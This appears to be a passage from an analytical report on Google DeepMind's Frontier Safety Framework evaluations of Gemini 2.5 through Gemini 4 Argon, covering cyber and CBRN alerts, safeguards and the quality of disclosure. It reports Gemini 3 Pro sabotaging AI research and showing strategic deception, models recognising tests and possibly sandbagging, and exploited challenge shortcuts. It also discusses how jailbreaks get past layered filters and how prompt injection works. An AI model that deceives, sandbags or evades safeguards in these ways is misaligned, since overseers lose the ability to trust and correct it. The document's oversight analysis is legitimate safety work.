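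Google also said its security already met level 2 on RAND's scale, the level it recommended for this CCL. It prepared an internal safety case based on the mitigations and the attempts to defeat them, and the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch.

### Two responses under the same rules

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| New alert | Cyber uplift level 1 | CBRN uplift level 1 |
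| Google's judgement on the CCL | Not reached | Not ruled out |
| Access at first release | Free to anyone | Paying subscribers, with a daily limit |
| When Google disclosed the alert | Almost certainly 34 days after release | In the card for the launch |
| Response that Google reported | More frequent tests and faster work on mitigations | Safeguards at launch and further study |
| Safety case | None reported | Internal, with council review before launch |

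Google wrote in the Deep Think card that it had taken a precautionary approach because it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. In effect, it treated Deep Think as though it had reached the CCL, and under version 2.0 of the framework, a model at a misuse CCL needed an approved safety case before general availability. Google didn't present the safeguards as something every alert requires, so the card doesn't show that it once read its framework that way.

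The cyber alert is a better test of what Google thought an alert alone required. Google left the model on the market while it worked on mitigations, which fits the reading that an alert obliges Google only to make a plan. The response also fits the expectation in version 2.0 that most plans would centre on mitigations, since speeding up that work was half of what Google announced.

The difference between "not reached" and "not ruled out" therefore had large practical consequences. Google's tests were incomplete for both models, yet it concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the cyber CCL, even though it thought revised versions might within months, and decided to take precautions in case Deep Think had reached the CBRN CCL. More caution is reasonable for CBRN threats, which could cause mass casualties, and the experts' findings on Deep Think were more worrying than a capture-the-flag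 score. But Google has not explained how much doubt would keep it from reporting that a model has "not reached" a CCL.

### Do the results support Google's conclusions?

Stein-Perlman examined several AI companies' test reports in spring 2025, before the Deep Think launch. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he argued that companies publish test scores and then declare their models safe without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. He criticised OpenAI and Anthropic on the same grounds.

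On biological and chemical risks, he objected that Google had published only the results of six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, without comparing the model with human experts. Readers could not tell whether Google believed the model was weaker than an expert, or that it was safe even if it was stronger. Google had based its conclusion mainly on open-ended testing, but had shared almost no details of it.

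Google can reasonably keep some of that material secret, because a precise account of where the model helps and where it fails would help an attacker. In the Deep Think card, Google gave this reason for withholding its threat models. But it doesn't explain why Google gave no human comparison for the multiple-choice tests, or why it didn't say what result would change its mind. In August, Google at least said how many experts took part in its new exercise and what it asked them, though it did not publish their estimates.

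Stein-Perlman's view on cyberattacks softened slightly between his two posts. In the earlier one, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he wrote that Google had failed to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. He liked the tests but suspected that Google had not given the model the tools and instructions it needed to do its best (poor elicitation). In the later post he accepted that the reported scores were low enough to suggest that the model was not dangerous, but he still objected that Google did not publish its thresholds.

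If he was right about elicitation, the safety buffer was smaller than Google estimated. A model that solves four of twelve hard challenges with basic tools might solve eight with better ones, and real attackers have months to improve their tools.

The June technical report answered part of this criticism. Google disclosed that its software prompted the model to plan and revise its plans, and let it run commands and Python programs. It also disclosed the number of attempts the model was allowed, which was generous. But Google described the setup as "simple", so the scores may still understate what a skilled user could achieve. The external testers also found high cyber capability, using simulated company networks with defences and incomplete information.

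Stein-Perlman's most telling example comes from the machine-learning tests, where one set of experiments produced two very different results. Google used RE-Bench, a set of research tasks on which a score of 0 matches a poor starting solution and 1 matches a good human-written solution. If the starting solution gets 20 points and the human solution gets 60, a model that gets 50 points has a score of (50 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.75.

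According to Stein-Perlman, Google first reported an average of about 0.15, based on single attempts. In the May revision, Google recalculated the average as 0.73 using the method of METR, an evaluation organisation, which takes the model's best result from many runs totalling 32 hours. The change was an improvement, because a real user can also run a model many times and keep the best answer. Google corrected the figure openly but left an older sentence in the card saying that the model achieved roughly 10 to 30 per cent of expert performance.

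Google's explanation also changed. In the May card, it argued that the model was "still far from matching human performance" and so probably couldn't speed up AI research much. In June, Google said it had set the alert threshold above human performance. In August, Deep Think averaged 0.96, close to the score of the human-written solutions but still below the threshold.

A threshold above human level is defensible because the tasks are short and self-contained, which suits AI systems, while real research involves long projects and extensive background knowledge. But in the May and June versions, Google mentioned how high the threshold was only after the score had risen almost fivefold. Google may have chosen the threshold long before, but outsiders can't tell because it wasn't published in advance.

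These complaints apply to the industry's reporting in general, and Google's was not the worst. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares chemical and biological test reports with a proposed reporting standard. It counts the Gemini 2.5 Pro report among the most detailed of spring 2025, along with those for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

The comments on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* include no reply from Google DeepMind. One commenter asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation. Another defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require the long-term memory and continuous learning that real work does, so high scores may exaggerate how useful a model would be to an attacker. If so, Google's tests could either overstate or understate that usefulness.

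Stein-Perlman was unsure how much this mattered, since he did not expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. Deep Think is some evidence against his view, because Google spent longer testing it, found a worrying result and, by its own account, added protections before launch.

Outsiders need different information to judge Google's safety argument for each model. Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable enough to be very dangerous, and critics could at least compare that claim with the test scores. The argument for Deep Think depends on whether the safeguards work. Google listed the safeguards and said that it had tested them, but it published neither the safety case nor any figures on how often its testers got past them.

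## Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro: repeated alerts below the critical level

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. The model reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, as the Gemini 2.5 models had. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached it in February 2026, as did Gemini 3.7 Flash that August. Each time, Google judged that the model was still below the Critical Capability Level (CCL) and released it.

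### A safety report on launch day

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out at the same time as the model. The Stack, a technology news site, linked to the report in its launch coverage and recommended it as a quick remedy for the hype. The public had waited 34 days for comparable results on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 25-page report covers only severe risks. In April 2025, Google had reported its findings on these risks in a 17-page model card that also covered benchmarks and everyday content safety. The new report gives each CCL's definition beside Google's verdict, explains how Google thinks each kind of harm might occur, and describes the test set-up in an appendix.

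Google ran its full tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats on a "similar earlier version" of the model, and the outside testers also used an earlier version. Much of the testing must therefore have happened before Google finished the model, something nobody could establish for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google did not repeat all the tests on the released version. It relied on general capability tests, which found no material change, and on a few extra CBRN checks.

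### Four risk areas without an alert

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold in August 2025, and Google could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL. Google DeepMind later reported that it had ruled this out after further analysis. It also reported that Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold under version 3.0 of the framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

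Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the CBRN alert that an earlier model had, but Google had changed how it measured the danger between the two models. The newer model showed no obvious loss of knowledge. It did notably better than Deep Think on questions about DNA cloning and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. But experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found little that an attacker could not get from the web, apart from some saved time. Google did not say whether the model would have reached the old threshold.

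Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with either AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the internet alone. Unlike a quiz, a trial like this can show whether good written answers help people who lack practical skill. Google called the results a useful signal but did not include them in the report.

To test for harmful manipulation, Google recruited 610 people online. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot, and others read flashcards with common arguments about it. Google then compared how much their opinions changed and whether they would donate to a cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures but not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google found Gemini 3 Pro well below the alert threshold.

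Google later put the largest effect on beliefs at an odds ratio of 3.6. At that ratio, if 20 per cent of the flashcard readers changed their minds, for example, about 47 per cent of the chatbot users would change theirs. Google has not said how high the ratio would have to be to set off an alert.

Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled the scores of the Gemini 2.5 models on two of the five RE-Bench machine-learning research tasks that Google used. Google still placed the model's overall result "substantially below" the alert threshold. According to a later card, the average was 1.04, slightly better than the human-written solutions.

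On the misalignment tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges. Google also found transcripts in which the model's reasoning referred to being in an artificial environment. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", on any of the tests in the report. Google looked for sandbagging and found no examples.

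### Eleven of twelve, then none of thirteen

Google based its cyber assessment on more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. Its researchers divided each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what every phase had cost and how much of it AI might foreseeably automate. For example, if building the tools accounts for 40 per cent of an attack's cost and AI can do half of that work, the attacker saves about 20 per cent. Google used these estimates, which it did not publish, to interpret its test results.

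Google DeepMind then ran the hard challenges from its key skills benchmark, the same family of hacking exercises that had triggered the alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. On two of the 11, the model found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts, concluded that it could probably have solved both properly, and counted them as solved.

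Some of the improvement may come from a better test setup. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro web search, a tool for reading long files and more steps per attempt, and cautioned against strict comparisons with older models. It also mentioned larger "attempt budgets", but those can't explain the gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 100 attempts per challenge, while Gemini 3 Pro had 75. The added tools and steps make the test more realistic, since an attacker would use them too.

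The result put Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold and left the benchmark with almost no room to measure stronger models. Google had expected this and had commissioned 13 harder challenges from the same outside developer. The older challenges test single tasks, such as writing code to exploit a known weakness. The newer ones require a model to carry out a whole attack, for example by scouting a network, breaking in, mapping what is inside and breaking in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google cited this "preliminary" result as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

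Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero out of 13 is good evidence that it could not reliably carry out a complete attack alone, but the CCL concerns how much a model helps a human attacker. A model that completes three of four stages and then gets stuck scores zero, even though it could save a lot of work for a human attacker who took over at that point. Google had built the key skills benchmark to measure this kind of partial help, but because that benchmark was nearly saturated, Google relied on a measure of autonomy instead.

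A score that counts only complete attacks can also rise suddenly. Suppose an attack has four stages and a model has a 20 per cent chance of getting through each. It completes the attack on 0.16 per cent of attempts (0.2⁴), and has about an 11 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 75 independent attempts. At 50 per cent per stage, it completes the attack on 6.25 per cent of attempts, and its chance of at least one success in 75 rises to about 99 per cent. Making the model two and a half times as likely to pass each stage therefore moves its score from probably zero to almost certainly full marks. A count of completed stages would show the improvement much earlier, but Google did not report one.

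Google's experts reviewed the results before deciding that the model was below the CCL. Google described the kinds of evidence the experts used but not what score on the 13 new challenges would have changed their decision.

### What the outside testers found

Google included findings from outside testers in every domain, which it had not done for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cyber testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as using standard tools and basic reverse engineering (working out how a program works from its finished code). It did worse on hard tasks. These findings fit Google's conclusion but add little to it because they don't include figures.

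Outside CBRN testers found that the model could save trained users time but gave untrained users little help and sometimes hindered them. On radiological and nuclear risks, testers rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four grades. Other testers sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and got few overtly harmful answers. This test measured how often the model misbehaves, not how well it persuades, which is what the manipulation CCL concerns.

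The most concerning findings came from tests of sabotage and deception. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though not consistently, and that it had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter such behaviour but thought severe harm very unlikely, because the model was poor at stealth.

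Google named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers at the launch, but the report refers only to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't match a company to a finding. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post about the report credited Google for publishing on release day but objected to the anonymity. The commenter argued that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts and say that they had no grave concerns. The public has Google's summary of the testers' work and Google's assurance that their work agreed with its own.

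### Gemini 3.1 Pro and its mitigations

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and returned to a shorter reporting format. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), gives the results in a table near the end and refers readers to the November report for more detail.

Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro fully, mostly in Deep Think mode. It ran additional cyberattack tests because earlier models had crossed the alert threshold, and found "an increase in cyber capabilities" over Gemini 3 Pro. The new model also reached the alert threshold but, in Google's judgement, still fell short of the CCL. Deep Think mode was no more capable at hacking than the ordinary mode, and did considerably worse once Google accounted for its higher running costs.

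Google gave no scores for cyber, the only area where Gemini 3.1 Pro set off an alert, so readers don't know whether the model solved the twelfth hard challenge or any of the 13 new ones. The card does give precise figures for areas without an alert. For example, the model's RE-Bench average rose to 1.27, and it cut the running time of one program from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. As of July 2026, Google DeepMind still listed Gemini 3 Pro as the only model with a separate safety report.

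The card does not mention outside testers either, although California's SB 53 by then required large developers to report on the role of such testers. Google may have reported this in another document.

For cyberattacks, Google added that it would "continue to deploy mitigations in this domain". To find out which, a reader has to go back to the November report, where Google mentions:

- filters that steer the model's response to certain requests;
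- training that brings its answers into line with safety rules;
- screening of what users type in;
- internal and external teams that try to defeat these protections, including with jailbreaks.

Google said its guardrails "may include" the first three, so even this list is tentative. For cybersecurity, it said the model may analyse publicly known weaknesses and answer general questions about attack methods if the information is easy to find and no specific target is involved, but should refuse concrete help with an attack. Much of the rest of the passage deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Defences against prompt injection protect Gemini's users from other people but do little to stop a user who is the attacker.

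The list is also shorter than the one for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which included monitoring usage and closing accounts. Google may well have kept those measures, but it did not mention them for Gemini 3 Pro. It also did not repeat that its protection of the model's weights met level 2 on the RAND scale.

Outsiders can only partly check whether these mitigations are adequate. Anyone with access to Gemini can send it requests and see what it refuses. A successful jailbreak would prove that the mitigations have a hole, but failing to find one would prove very little. Google DeepMind assessed that its cyber mitigations "substantially reduce the risk posed" by Gemini 3 Pro, but it did not say how often its own testers got past them or how much reduction would be enough.

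None of this breached version 3.0, which required a safety case only at the CCL. Google added tests and also kept safeguards in place for a model it considered below that level. But "continue to deploy" may mean that the safeguards stayed the same even though the model had become more capable.

### The Flash models

Google's Flash models are faster and cheaper than the Pro line. Google tested some of them fully and approved others largely on the results of an earlier model.

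| Model | Basis for the cyber finding | Cyber alert | Cyber scores in the main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Full evaluation | Reached | 11 of 12 and 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Full evaluation and extra cyber tests | Reached | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro results and extra cyber tests | Mentioned only for earlier models | None |
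| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro results and extra cyber tests | Mentioned only for earlier models | None |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Full evaluation | Reached | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | Gemini 3.7 Flash results | Not mentioned | None |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) argued that the model "excels at agents and coding" but had no meaningful new capabilities in the framework's risk areas compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) made the same argument, but that model's benchmarks make it harder to accept. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49 per cent on a test of long software projects, compared with 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 63.9 per cent on a test of machine-learning engineering, up from 42.6. Google ran extra cyber tests on both Flash models and found them below the CCL. It reported no extra tests on machine-learning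 research, although the gain there was just as clear.

Both cards also lack a finding on the Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) that Google added to the framework in April. Google had evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro before those levels existed, so that model's results could not show whether the Flash models had reached one.

In July, Google strengthened the CBRN and cyber safeguards of Gemini 3.6 Flash to make it more resistant to jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) also reported the change. This is clearer evidence of action than another promise to "continue", but Google still did not quantify the improvement, and it listed jailbreak resistance among the model's known limitations in the same model card.

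Google gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a full evaluation, and the model again triggered the CBRN alert. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), some expert testers got accurate, usable information for every step of both scenarios they tried. Google still placed the model below the CCL because the average scores were modest and experts had to steer it to get certain details. That is reasonable if the concern is an untrained attacker, who would not know how to steer the model.

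The finding on the lower CBRN level, the TCL, is harder to reconcile with this. Google ruled it out because the model lacked the "actionable depth necessary to complete priority harm journeys", but its explanation for the CCL, one row down, is that some experts had obtained actionable information for the full journey. Perhaps Google meant that the model could not provide that depth without an expert's guidance. The card explains the cyber alert in one sentence, which repeats that the model reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. It links to a separate framework report for more detail.

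Three weeks later, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states that the model did not perform materially better than Gemini 3.7 Flash in the framework's risk areas and was therefore unlikely to reach any TCL or CCL. It reports no additional cyber testing like the testing Google did for the 3.5 and 3.6 models.

Google's launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, gives a different impression. Google credited the model's gains in coding and reasoning partly to "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity". The same core model powers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised version that helped one Google team find a critical weakness in under two hours, work that usually takes months. Google restricts that version to trusted defenders because it has looser cyber safeguards.

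Both accounts can be true. Google says it concentrated on finding and fixing weaknesses and gave less priority to exploiting them, and the specialised version may have skills that the ordinary one lacks. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) had reported such a gap between an earlier Cyber version and the mainline Flash models. But finding a weakness is also an early step in many attacks. A new cyber test is the obvious precaution when a company trains a model heavily in cybersecurity after its predecessor has already set off the cyber alert.

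In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind wrote that when a model stays below an alert threshold, the safety buffer lets the company assume that any model it builds before its next scheduled tests will also stay below the CCL. Gemini 3.7 Flash was above the threshold for both cyberattacks and CBRN threats, so Google could not use the buffer to clear its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in those areas. The case for Gemini 3.8 Flash depends entirely on the claim that it was not materially more dangerous than 3.7 Flash, and Google published no results to support that claim.

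### An alert that stays on

The first cyber alert, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, was informative because it was new. Readers learn almost nothing when a stronger successor reaches the same alert threshold, so they need to know how much of the buffer below the critical level remains.

Seventeen months passed between the releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, far longer than the three-month testing interval in version 1.0 of the framework. Google had warned in May 2025 that revised models might reach the cyber CCL within a few months, but it says none of the models in the table did. Two possible explanations, either of which would be reassuring, are that the alert threshold was too low or that skill at hacking exercises carries over poorly to real attacks.

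Google redefined the cyber CCL two months before it launched Gemini 3 Pro and did not report how the model would have performed under the old definition. Some of the gap between the alert and the CCL may therefore be due to the redefinition.

The evidence has become less standardised. In 2025, readers could compare models on the same 12 hard challenges, allowing for changes in equipment. Google then added a preliminary result on 13 challenges, and later reported only "additional testing". Outsiders therefore now depend more on the judgement of Google's experts.

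Google has a good case for working this way. An alert is supposed to trigger closer study, and for most of these models it did. It makes sense to start with a test that takes few resources and errs towards caution, and to save more demanding tests for models that trigger an alert. Google DeepMind (2025) described its broader risk assessments as building on the early warning tests, so it never meant the alert to be a final assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Google belongs, also acknowledges that cyber thresholds are difficult to set and evaluate. A company that kept using an outdated test just to be consistent would learn less about its models.

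Google also showed some caution by counting the two shortcut solutions against Gemini 3 Pro. It says it allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards.

Critics who accept most of this can still object that they cannot follow the reasoning. Zach Stein-Perlman complained in 2025 that AI companies published scores without explaining how the scores supported their conclusions. The 2026 model cards give conclusions about cyberattacks but omit the scores. The independent commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* recommends that Google commit to stating when it will seek outside input, which matters more as the decision comes to depend on expert judgement. It also says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the TCL for stealth and situational awareness.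 Google has since concluded that Gemini 3.7 Flash has not reached that level.

Google released three Flash models in six weeks, a pace that makes outside checks even harder. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Google has not disclosed whether it trained any of them with enough computing power to fall under the EU's rules on the riskiest models.

The critics have the stronger argument about reporting, although they have not shown that any of these models had reached the cyber CCL. The need to keep attack methods secret can't explain the missing scores, because a count of solved challenges doesn't help an attacker, and Google published that count for Gemini 3 Pro. Version 3.1 of the framework lets Google respond to a persistent alert by moving the threshold, but the same problem would then recur at a higher threshold. Google could instead report every new model's results on the 13 harder challenges,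 stage by stage, and say beforehand what result would make it treat the model as having reached the CCL.

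## Gemini 4 Argon: when a critical level could not be ruled out

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and opened it to subscribers and developers on 13 October. For the first time since Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the company did not report that a new model was clearly below the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It reported doubts about whether the model was below two of them, those for cyberattacks and biological threats, and described new safeguards.

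### Two weeks of restricted access

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented the model as suited to coding, office work and cyber defence, and said it was "rolling out soon". At first, only trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program could use it, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Google said it was still improving the model's guardrails with feedback from early testers. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access.

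Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* reported that Google opened the model to developers and businesses worldwide and to subscribers on 13 October. In the Gemini app, access required a paid AI Pro or AI Ultra plan. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index gives the same date for Argon's card. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach to safety that day, and Google also released a much longer safety and security report.

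| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| First users outside Google | Anyone, free of charge, on 25 March 2025 | Selected cyber defenders, from 30 September 2026 |
| Wider access | The same day | 13 October 2026 |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | 28 April 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| Delay after the first outside use | 34 days | 13 days |
| Delay after wider access | 34 days | None |

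Google did much better on the issue critics raised in 2025. Ordinary users could read the findings on the day they got the model, and only a selected group had access to it earlier.

The 13 days still matter because version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework required Google to complete its risk assessment before the Fairwind partners got access, unless that access counted as a low-risk deployment. Fairwind may be small and private enough for that exception, but it is hard to call a deployment low-risk when the model might greatly help with cyberattacks.

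It is also unclear whether California's SB 53 required Google to publish its report by 30 September. The deadline does not apply to access given mainly for development or evaluation. Google was collecting feedback from its early testers, which fits this exception. But it promotes Fairwind as a way to protect defenders before new threats arrive, which is using the model rather than testing it.

### "Approaching" a critical level

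Version 3.1 of the framework almost certainly applied to Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which no earlier version had, and 3.1 was still the newest version in late September.

In the executive summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, Google reported "a significant step up in capability" over previous Gemini models in the areas that the framework covers. It then wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds:

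- the CCL called Cyber Uplift Level 1, for significant help to people who carry out high-impact cyberattacks;
- the CCL called CBRN Uplift Level 1, but only for biological information;
- the TCL for stealth and situational awareness.

The word "approaching" is strange here. An alert already means that a model is approaching a CCL, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had set off alerts for both cyberattacks and CBRN threats in August. Google considered Argon a clear step up from its predecessors, so it should have had little doubt that Argon was approaching the two CCLs. Taken literally, the sentence is a weaker warning than the alerts for Gemini 3.7 Flash, even though Argon is the stronger model.

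Google more likely meant that it could not rule out that Argon had reached them. It said the same about Deep Think in 2025, and this reading would explain why it added safeguards "in response to these capability changes". Mowshowitz also reads the summary this way, taking the main finding to be that Argon's capabilities may have crossed important thresholds for catastrophic risk.

The choice of word affects whether Google owed a safety case or only a response plan. The likelier reading should require a safety case, but a company that wanted to avoid committing itself could still cite the literal reading.

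As with Deep Think, the finding concerns the model without its safeguards, so good behaviour in the public version doesn't count against it.

The summary does not list the CCLs for harmful manipulation or machine-learning research among the levels that could not be ruled out. On research, Google found no significant acceleration of AI development as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of the work.

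### How strong is the evidence?

As with Deep Think, the case for releasing Argon depends more on the safeguards than on the capability tests. For example, if Google failed to draw out the model's full hacking ability, the model is more dangerous than the tests showed, but Google had already decided to treat it with caution.

A reader might still want to know how far Argon exceeded the old alert thresholds. Google's report has about twelve pages on CBRN threats, including separate assessments of the CCL and the TCL, followed by a short section on "additional static evaluations" (fixed sets of questions). This order is sensible because multiple-choice scores had become a poor guide to practical danger by the time of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

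The cyber chapter is shorter, at about seven pages. Google gave the most space, about fifteen pages, to manipulation, even though it reported no doubt about any threshold there.

Mowshowitz reports that Argon also recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, and found evidence both for and against this having distorted the results. Google discussed deliberate underperformance in the CBRN chapter. If Argon deliberately underperformed on the biology and hacking tests, that could only make Google's warning too mild. Underperformance would do more to weaken reassuring conclusions, such as those on manipulation, because they depend on the model having tried.

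Press coverage of Argon's cyber skills mostly concerned defence. Hindustan Times reported that the model scored 68 per cent on CWE-bench, a test of fixing security weaknesses, tying for first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. Such a score can't show whether a model has reached the cyber CCL, because fixing a flaw in code is different from breaking into a network and Google doesn't define the CCL by comparison with rivals.

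One of Google's own examples is more revealing. The company said Argon had discovered a weakness in software that hospitals around the world use. The weakness exposed sensitive personal information, and other frontier models had missed it. An attacker who found the same flaw first could have exploited it. The example also weakens an argument that the framework would allow in a safety case, that a rival's public model already offers the same help with weaker protections. If Argon finds flaws that its rivals miss, some of its help is new. (Google doesn't appear to have relied on that argument for Argon.)

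### Safeguards for the public version

Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian account of the wider release, reports that in Google's internal tests, the model refused dangerous requests, such as writing code to exploit a weakness or making biological weapons, and blocked more CBRN prompts than earlier models.

Google added three layers of protection against jailbreaks to Argon, and all three work during the conversation. The first examines the request and its context. The second uses components inside the system to catch harmful requests that look harmless. The third follows the model's reasoning and stops the conversation if it becomes dangerous. This layer can interrupt an answer, which Deep Think's offline monitoring could not do.

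Behind these layers, Google uses automated filters ranging from simple pattern matching to AI classifiers. It continues to look for deliberate misuse after launch and can act against the accounts responsible. Google calls the overall approach defence in depth.

The benefit of several layers depends on whether they fail in different ways. Suppose each of three layers misses one dangerous request in ten. If their failures are independent, one dangerous request in a thousand gets past all three (0.1³). If they tend to miss the same requests, such as those with unusual phrasing, as many as one in ten could get through.

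Even with independent layers, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, about 700 attempts give an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5). Closing accounts is an important part of the defence because it limits how many attempts a person can make.

Google gave eight pages of its report to these misuse safeguards, which it tested in two ways. Coverage evaluations, run for cyberattacks and CBRN threats, check whether the safeguards apply to the range of requests that should trigger them. Adversarial robustness tests, run for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm, assess how well the safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them and how serious a successful jailbreak would be.

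This improves on what Google did for Deep Think, when it listed its safeguards and said it had tested them. Readers can now at least see which questions Google asked. But Mowshowitz found the description of the safeguards vague, which he attributes to trade secrets. Secrecy about the filters also makes them harder to get around, but Google could publish how many hours its testers needed to find a serious jailbreak while withholding their method.

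The best-known safety figure for Argon concerns a different danger, prompt injection. Punto Informatico reported that the model follows malicious hidden instructions in only 0.7 per cent of cases. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) cites a matching figure for Argon on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Like Google's earlier defences against prompt injection, this resistance does little to stop malicious users.

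### Trusted access

Google launched the Fairwind Program in early September, before it announced Argon. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the members as a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* adds healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of high-priority defenders. The program is meant to let members find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers get access to equally capable models.

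Defenders need a model that will do things the public version refuses. For example, a security team may have to write code that exploits a weakness to prove that it is serious. The day after the announcement, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google was offering defenders access without guardrails.

For these users, the main safeguard is Google's choice of who gets access. Refusals and filters offer little protection where Google has switched them off, and the defenders received something close to the "unmitigated model" in Google's finding. The arrangement is reasonable if Google vets its partners well and they protect their accounts. A criminal who stole a hospital's login would have a more dangerous tool than any subscriber has. Google's report includes a section on Fairwind, but outsiders still have to trust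 Google's choice of members.

Fairwind addresses only one of the two CCLs. A telecommunications company has good reason to ask how attackers might exploit its network, but no comparable reason to ask for detailed help with pathogens. Restricting early access also kept Argon's biological knowledge from the public for two weeks, giving Google time to improve its filters. After 13 October, protection against biological misuse depended on the safeguards in the public version.

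When Google released the model more widely, it also extended access to Fairwind, according to Punto Informatico. This meant that more defenders could benefit and that Google had more partners to vet.

### Security, residual risk and the safety case

For the CBRN and cyber CCLs, version 3.1 recommends Security Level 2+ for the model's weights. The safety and security mitigations chapter of Google's report covers training, filters, monitoring, control of the model and trusted access, but has no separate section on protecting the weights.

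The framework also calls for an assessment of residual risk. Google's executive summary mentions "a holistic risk assessment" and refers to the chapter on loss of control, where the holistic assessments cover AI research and models escaping human oversight. For misuse, such as cyberattacks and biology, the nearest equivalent is the conclusion to the safeguards chapter.

The chapters on misuse also have no separate section for the safety case, though they contain much of the material for one: an account of how harm might occur, an estimate of the model's abilities, and tests of the safeguards. In its summary of the findings, Google stated the conclusion that a safety case would have to support, that with its mitigations the model "remains safe to use".

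The Deep Think card reported an internal safety case and its review. A similar sentence about Argon, with the date of approval, would have shown that Google was treating "approaching" as "may have reached", and whether the approval came before 30 September or only before 13 October. The date matters because Google was still working on the guardrails when the first partners got access, so a safety case from September would have had to rely mainly on the vetting of those partners.

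### More than an alert had brought

The cyber alerts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not lead Google to restrict general access to either model. Google responded with more tests and mitigations that it described only briefly. With Argon, it held back general access, added protections during the conversation and reported separate tests of its safeguards in the two areas of concern.

The contrast supports the view that Google treats an alert as a reason to plan and a possible CCL as a reason to act before release. But the two-week delay may have had other causes. Google publicly linked its gradual rollout to unfinished guardrails and to the US government's process. The Indian Express adds that Google wanted to avoid a dispute with the government like the one Anthropic had over its Mythos models. An early-access programme is also commercially attractive to Google, which sells cloud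 and security services to the programme's members.

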